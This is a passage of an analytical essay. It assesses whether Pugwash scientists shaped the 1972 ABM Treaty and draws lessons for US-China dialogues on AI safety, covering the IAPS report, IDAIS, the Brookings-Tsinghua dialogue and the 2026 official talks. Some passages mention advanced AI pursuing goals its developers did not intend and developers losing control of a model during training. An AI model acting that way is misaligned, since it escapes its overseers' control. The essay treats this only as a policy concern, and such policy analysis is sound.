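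In the middle column, there is a 28% chance that the Soviet Union would have rejected the limits if Pugwash had not existed. That would still be a remarkable result for such a small organisation, but it means that the Soviets would probably have accepted the limits anyway. The calculation considers only whether they would have accepted, so it leaves out the possibility that Pugwash just made them agree sooner or made the negotiations easier.

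### Martin's verdicts

Martin uses the case to test six claims that supporters make about Track II talks:

| Claim | Evidence from the ABM case |
|---|---|
| The talks produce new policy ideas | None |
| They change what participants want their governments to do | Strong |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak |
| Participants pass on their ideas and so change government policy | Weak |
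| Sharing information and building relationships make each side more confident that the other will keep an agreement | None for sharing information, strong for building relationships |
| Participants improve policy by promoting solutions that both sides can accept | Weak |

Martin found no sign that either government used Pugwash to tell the other about its ABM plans or the limits it would accept. Official negotiators handled those questions, and Pugwash had no close connection to the negotiators. The scientists came to trust each other, but Martin doubts that this trust spread to officials. Kubbig (1998), who has also studied Pugwash's part in the treaty, similarly describes the conferences as a historically significant but limited forum for communication.

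Martin draws three conditions for success from the links that held up best. Participants need good access to decision makers, a window of opportunity when leaders already have other reasons to favour the policy, and trust in each other, which takes frequent contact. Other cases give some support to the condition about access. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that supporters of disarmament had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After the political system opened up in 1989, they became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted.

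### Objections to the case study

When Martin published the study online, a doctoral student working on the history of arms control commented with a worry that Martin had picked Pugwash because it was a success. A researcher who studies only a famous success cannot tell how often similar talks fail, or whether the failures had the same features. Martin replied that the aim was to find out how much good Track II talks can do at their best. Martin suspects that a few big successes account for most of the value of such talks, which would make the best case matter more than the typical one. But Martin agreed that typical cases matter too, because they would show how rare the big successes are.

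This is a reasonable defence of choosing Pugwash, but it works only if the ABM Treaty was a success for Pugwash, which is in doubt. It also does little to show that the three conditions (access, timing and trust) made the difference. That would require comparing Pugwash to talks that failed, many of which may have met the same conditions. The same commenter suggested presenting the study as an account of how influence works, which a single case can illustrate well, and Martin liked this idea.

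Another commenter thought some of the conclusions were stronger than the evidence. Martin calls the treaty "a big win for Track II diplomacy" and says the case proves that such talks can have very large effects. But Martin rates the evidence of influence on the Soviet government as weak, and thinks there is about an even chance that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway. The commenter asked for probability ranges instead of phrases like "a good case".

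The doctoral student had asked whether Pugwash was necessary for the treaty or only helped. Martin answered that it was not strictly necessary. Without it, the Soviets would not have proposed extensive limits or been enthusiastic about them, but they might still have accepted an American proposal during the bargaining. Martin guessed that this was "quite unlikely" and that Pugwash had therefore made a very significant contribution. This guess is hard to reconcile with the two equally likely accounts, since in one of them the leaders would have agreed regardless. It also fits poorly with April 1970, when the Soviets quickly accepted low limits that the Americans had proposed. Martin's 50% estimate is the more careful judgement, and it supports calling the treaty a possible big win.

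### What the treaty achieved

Martin thinks the treaty's value was mostly diplomatic. It improved relations between the two governments and made later arms control talks easier, partly because both appeared to accept the same ideas about deterrence. But they agreed less than it seemed. American defence officials had insisted on the clause that allowed either side to withdraw, and, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they saw the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet deployments while the United States improved its own technology. By the 1980s, according to the PIR Center chapter, the two governments had swapped positions. The United States was interpreting the treaty broadly so that it could test defences in space, and the Soviet Union objected.

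Martin believes the treaty had only a small direct effect on the arms race. Neither country was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack in 1972, so the treaty stopped little that would otherwise have happened in the next few years. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Some supporters of the treaty have argued that the build-up of offensive missiles would have been far worse without it, but Martin finds it implausible that the stockpile would have grown much faster if both sides had been free to build ABMs. The student suggested that the interim agreement on offensive weapons may have mattered more. Martin agreed, and thought Pugwash had little or no influence on that agreement.

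## Lessons drawn for international dialogues on AI

The lessons for AI now drawn from Pugwash come mainly from later authors, who use Rubinson's review as a source on the Cold War. The most detailed are in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, October 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report advises organisers of talks between American and Chinese AI experts, and Pugwash is its main historical example. It cites Rubinson only on history, chiefly for Pugwash's contribution to the two treaties and for the Johnson administration's avoidance of Pugwash.

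In 2019, Matthijs Maas drew on Adler's work on arms control experts to derive lessons for military AI. Guest and colleagues cite Maas for the view that international expert networks seem to have helped nuclear arms control, and they hope AI experts will form one. The ABM case supports that view only in part. The American experts had worked out their argument before they took it to the Soviets, so any international community resulted from the talks and was not the source of the idea.

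Other writers called for a new Pugwash in more sweeping terms. A July 2023 commentary for Project Syndicate urged scientists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. A year later Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared Pugwash to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Gardels co-founded the institute that had just hosted one of these meetings in Venice. Gardels credits Pugwash with the ABM Treaty, the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. This list is longer than Rubinson's, and Gardels offers no evidence for it.

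### How IAPS used Pugwash

Guest and colleagues focused on Track II talks, mostly among technical experts, about catastrophes that could follow if an advanced AI system pursued goals its developers did not intend. They found little work on such talks, so they combined three kinds of evidence.

Guest and colleagues first looked for past events that brought people from rival countries together to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. Besides Pugwash, they chose the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. Only Pugwash fits both criteria well. At Asilomar, only 12 of 139 participants came from institutions in countries that were not American allies, and the workshops did not focus on catastrophic risks. Guest and colleagues then took advice from two handbooks by Track II practitioners, whose experience was mostly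 in resolving violent conflicts. Finally, they used their own judgement, though they had limited experience with AI safety dialogues. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, one of them, Fynn Heide, helped to develop the first IDAIS meeting, which took place the same month. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, and so has a stake in such dialogues.

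Rubinson's review advises organisers to look for funders with no strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish view of the rival country, because Eaton's patronage damaged Pugwash's credibility. For the same reason, it recommends inviting people who disagree about how to deal with that country.

Guest and colleagues also want participants to investigate problems together instead of negotiating. Pugwash's organisers believed that scientists could set aside their national loyalties, at least for a while. Kraft and Sachse found that participants could not really do this, but that the belief perhaps helped them stay on good terms when relations between their governments were bad. The IAPS paper suggests discussing technical questions, since these more often have right answers, and postponing arguments about US-China relations.

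The recommendations include shared meals and excursions, since Pugwash had a busy social programme, and a neutral venue that everyone can get a visa for. Participants also need to know how little influence some of their colleagues have at home. Otherwise trust may suffer when a company does the opposite of what its employee argued for at the meeting.

To protect participants from political attack, organisers can forbid them to reveal who said what, keep some names out of the press, and make clear that nobody is conducting foreign policy. Inviting experts from other countries may also make the meeting look less like a private channel to an adversary. But these measures have drawbacks. Asilomar's main organiser thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, and a confidential meeting might lose that benefit. And most of the other countries with leading AI researchers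 are American allies, so inviting their experts could make a meeting look skewed against China.

Nearly all of these lessons are about keeping a dialogue going, and Pugwash is a good source on that whether or not it affected the ABM Treaty. It is less useful for learning how to get governments to act, the step for which Martin found only weak evidence. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose well-connected participants, but they take that advice from the Track II handbooks.

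### Harms, and doubts about the analogy

Guest and colleagues at IAPS think a badly run dialogue could do more harm than good. People who hear that AI could cause a catastrophe also hear that it could be very powerful, and may decide that their own side should build it first. Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen people in policy and research react this way. Pugwash hardly faced this problem, because by 1957 both governments knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

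Attending a dialogue could also damage participants' reputations. Officials or the public may see them as consorting with an adversary, as happened to several Pugwash scientists, and would then take their warnings about AI less seriously.

Talks about safety may also spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes a model easier to control, but also more useful, including for military purposes. A participant might also reveal how advanced a country's systems are, by accident or to build trust. Rivals could then exploit a weakness, or race harder if they learned they were behind. In one formal model that Guest and Williams cite, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but in a later one it does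 so only when a small lead makes winning much more likely.

This risk is probably modest. The 2023 report points out that researchers can already share insights by publishing them or presenting them at conferences. Guest and Williams list many low-risk topics, such as lessons from safety audits, limits that no developer should cross, and ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally. The American scientists at Pugwash had an easier task because they could make their strategic argument against missile defences without revealing how any weapon worked.

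Guest and colleagues have doubts about the Pugwash comparison because the case is decades old and Chinese scientists had little to do with it. They still think Cold War relations between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better guide to US-China relations today than Cold War relations between the United States and China. They expect Chinese participants to be less free to speak than the Americans and, like the Soviets, to have closer ties to their government. In the ABM case, arguments reached the Soviet leadership mainly through such ties, so organisers should not simply try to avoid them.

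The papers that draw these lessons do not discuss whether Pugwash made a difference to the ABM Treaty, or mention that the case for Pugwash depends on how isolated Soviet and American scientists were from each other in 1957. Chinese and American AI researchers read each other's papers and meet at the same conferences. A dialogue can still give them time to discuss policy, but it is less likely to be the only place where they could hear a particular argument.

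### Two current dialogues

Martin's three conditions for success were access to decision makers, a window of opportunity, and trust built through frequent contact. Two of the best-known dialogues on AI meet them to different degrees.

| | Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Security experts, including former US officials; Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman on the American side, Xiao Qian on the Chinese side | AI scientists, including founders Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang |
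| Contact | Repeated meetings over seven years | Five meetings from October 2023 to April 2026 |
| Access to officials | Through former officials on the American side | Yao helps to lead China's AI safety institute |
| Effect on policy | Hass and Edelman name no specific decision | None established |

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing started their dialogue on AI and national security in about 2019. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview between Hass and Edelman, Edelman says the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Edelman is talking about the governments, whereas Martin's condition concerns the participants, who may well trust each other after seven years, as the scientists at Pugwash did. Hass recalls that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and that progress then came in jumps.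 This is a reason not to judge such a dialogue on one or two sessions.

IDAIS has met about every seven or eight months, roughly as often as Pugwash did. But much of the persuasion about ABMs happened in smaller meetings between Pugwash conferences. IDAIS has some contact of this kind. In March 2026, for example, Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

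Its access looks better in Beijing than in Washington. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from a research institute in California, lists Yao among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The hosts of the 2025 meeting in Shanghai included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre, according to the news site Huanqiu (2025). The best-known Western members are academics, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Shanghai statement, are based in Canada. Pugwash also had better connections in Moscow than in Washington by the late 1960s, but Soviet leaders were the ones who needed persuading about the ABM Treaty, whereas both governments probably need persuading about AI.

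The Chinese institute is the nearest thing to a policy effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. It also mentions Chinese participation in international forums as part of the institute's history, and stresses China's domestic priorities. But Carnegie's examples of international participation include the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which the British government ran, and a public statement on extinction risk. International contact may have helped, but this account is not evidence that IDAIS did.

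*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, makes the broader claim that Track II statements on AI "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". Its examples, from Ditchley and Beijing, are evidently the first two IDAIS statements. The claim may be true, but a negotiator can read a statement without changing position because of it.

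The subject of the IDAIS statements has also changed. In Venice in 2024 and then in Shanghai, the signatories focused mostly on keeping advanced AI under human control. In London in April 2026, they turned to terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. They warned that within a year, people with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities (Tsinghua University Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026). They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release, and to make this legally binding.

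This departs from the IAPS advice, which was to focus on AI accidents and say little about military uses such as cyberattacks, because national security makes people think competitively. But the London signatories focused on attackers whom both governments have reason to fear, which gives them a better chance of finding leaders already inclined to agree.

### The official talks of 2026

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of official talks on AI safety. The Biden administration had tried such talks once, at a meeting Hass calls "shambolic". He says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve.

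By September the US and Chinese governments had agreed to keep talking and had a specific proposal for a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also describes continuing mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

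This looks like a window of opportunity for a notification system. The leaders have put AI on their agenda, the measure costs little, and both governments worry about non-state actors. Hass thinks threats to critical infrastructure are the most pressing topic for the talks, and the London signatories chose the same topic. If an official agreement on AI-enabled cyberattacks follows, IDAIS could reasonably claim to have helped prepare for it, but this will be hard to prove because officials were already interested.

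The ABM Treaty is a poor precedent for persuading leaders to limit AI capabilities that they badly want. Soviet leaders may have accepted limits on ABMs only because they doubted that the technology would work. The American and Chinese governments have no such doubt about AI, and they are competing to have the best models.

The reasons for talking also differ. The former officials whom Chow interviewed valued the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. For the side that discloses such information, this is the risk that Guest and Williams warn about. Chinese officials can read the same interviews and may tell their experts to say less.

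### How AI differs from missile defence

In July 2026 Pugwash held a one-day workshop in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons, with 20 specialists from fields including computer science, law and industry. Its summary, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), reports that the participants found useful lessons in arms control but concluded that its models could not be transferred directly to AI.

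In AI, an expert with access to a head of government may not be enough, partly because private companies do much of the development. The Soviet government could end its own missile defence programme, and the American one depended only on whether Congress funded it. A government that wants to limit AI has to control companies that it also depends on. The Rome participants thought these companies even influence which forms of restraint people regard as realistic.

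Guest and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect participants to exert influence mainly by talking privately to their own organisations. But they also suggest that organisers consider excluding researchers who work on the most advanced systems, to keep knowledge from spreading. Those researchers are the participants most likely to influence the companies, so an organiser may have to choose between access to the companies and secrecy. The Rome workshop included people from industry, and the other participants welcomed this.

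AI is also a general-purpose technology. The ABM Treaty could define an interceptor and limit each site to 100. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) argues that AI fits poorly with treaties on capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor. The same model may help both a hospital and a hacker, and a government can't ban the hacker's use by counting models.

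Verification is harder for the same reason. Satellites could detect the launchers and radars that the ABM Treaty limited. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the large clusters of specialised chips used to train advanced models, which Guest and colleagues suggest governments could track. But an inspector who knows how many chips a country has still doesn't know what the country is doing with them. The Venice signatories wanted research into ways for states to check claims about training runs, such as independent audits or mechanisms built into chips. They proposed funds for safety and verification research that would eventually grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development.

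The Rome participants thought governments could agree on basic norms before knowing how to verify them, starting with the principle that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They proposed several layers of rules that would cover military uses of AI and leave most development alone. For instance, they suggested that governments restrict unannounced software updates and promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems.

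The Venice signatories went further and wanted developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it. They also thought governments could require independent experts to approve any further training of the most advanced models. The disagreement is about where the danger lies. Rules on military use could address most of it if it comes from armies that use AI recklessly, but they would come too late if a developer could lose control of a model during training.

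The workshop also applied the old strategic stability argument to AI. Better surveillance with AI could help governments verify an agreement, but it could also help them find an opponent's hidden missiles. That would make a first strike more tempting, just as a missile defence can.

### The case against Track II, and the reply

Hass, who has worked in government, has heard a good deal of scepticism there about whether outsiders can advance these discussions. Guest and Williams mention a more specific complaint from some American policymakers, that the United States has to make concessions to China just to hold a dialogue. That complaint applies mainly to official talks, but it could also make officials less willing to listen to people who come back from unofficial ones.

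Edelman replies that officials lack the time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of every question. Outsiders can do that work and explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can deny any connection if nothing comes of it. Edelman claims only that Track II can produce ideas that officials would not otherwise have had, not that it has better access than official diplomacy.

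The ABM case does not support this sensible defence, because Pugwash spread an argument that already existed. Organisers who cite Pugwash should therefore promise more readily that their dialogues will persuade people than that they will produce new ideas. The failed Biden meeting suggests another, more modest use for a group like Edelman's. If the two governments arrived with different agendas, former officials who had spent years talking to their Chinese counterparts could have warned them of the mismatch beforehand.
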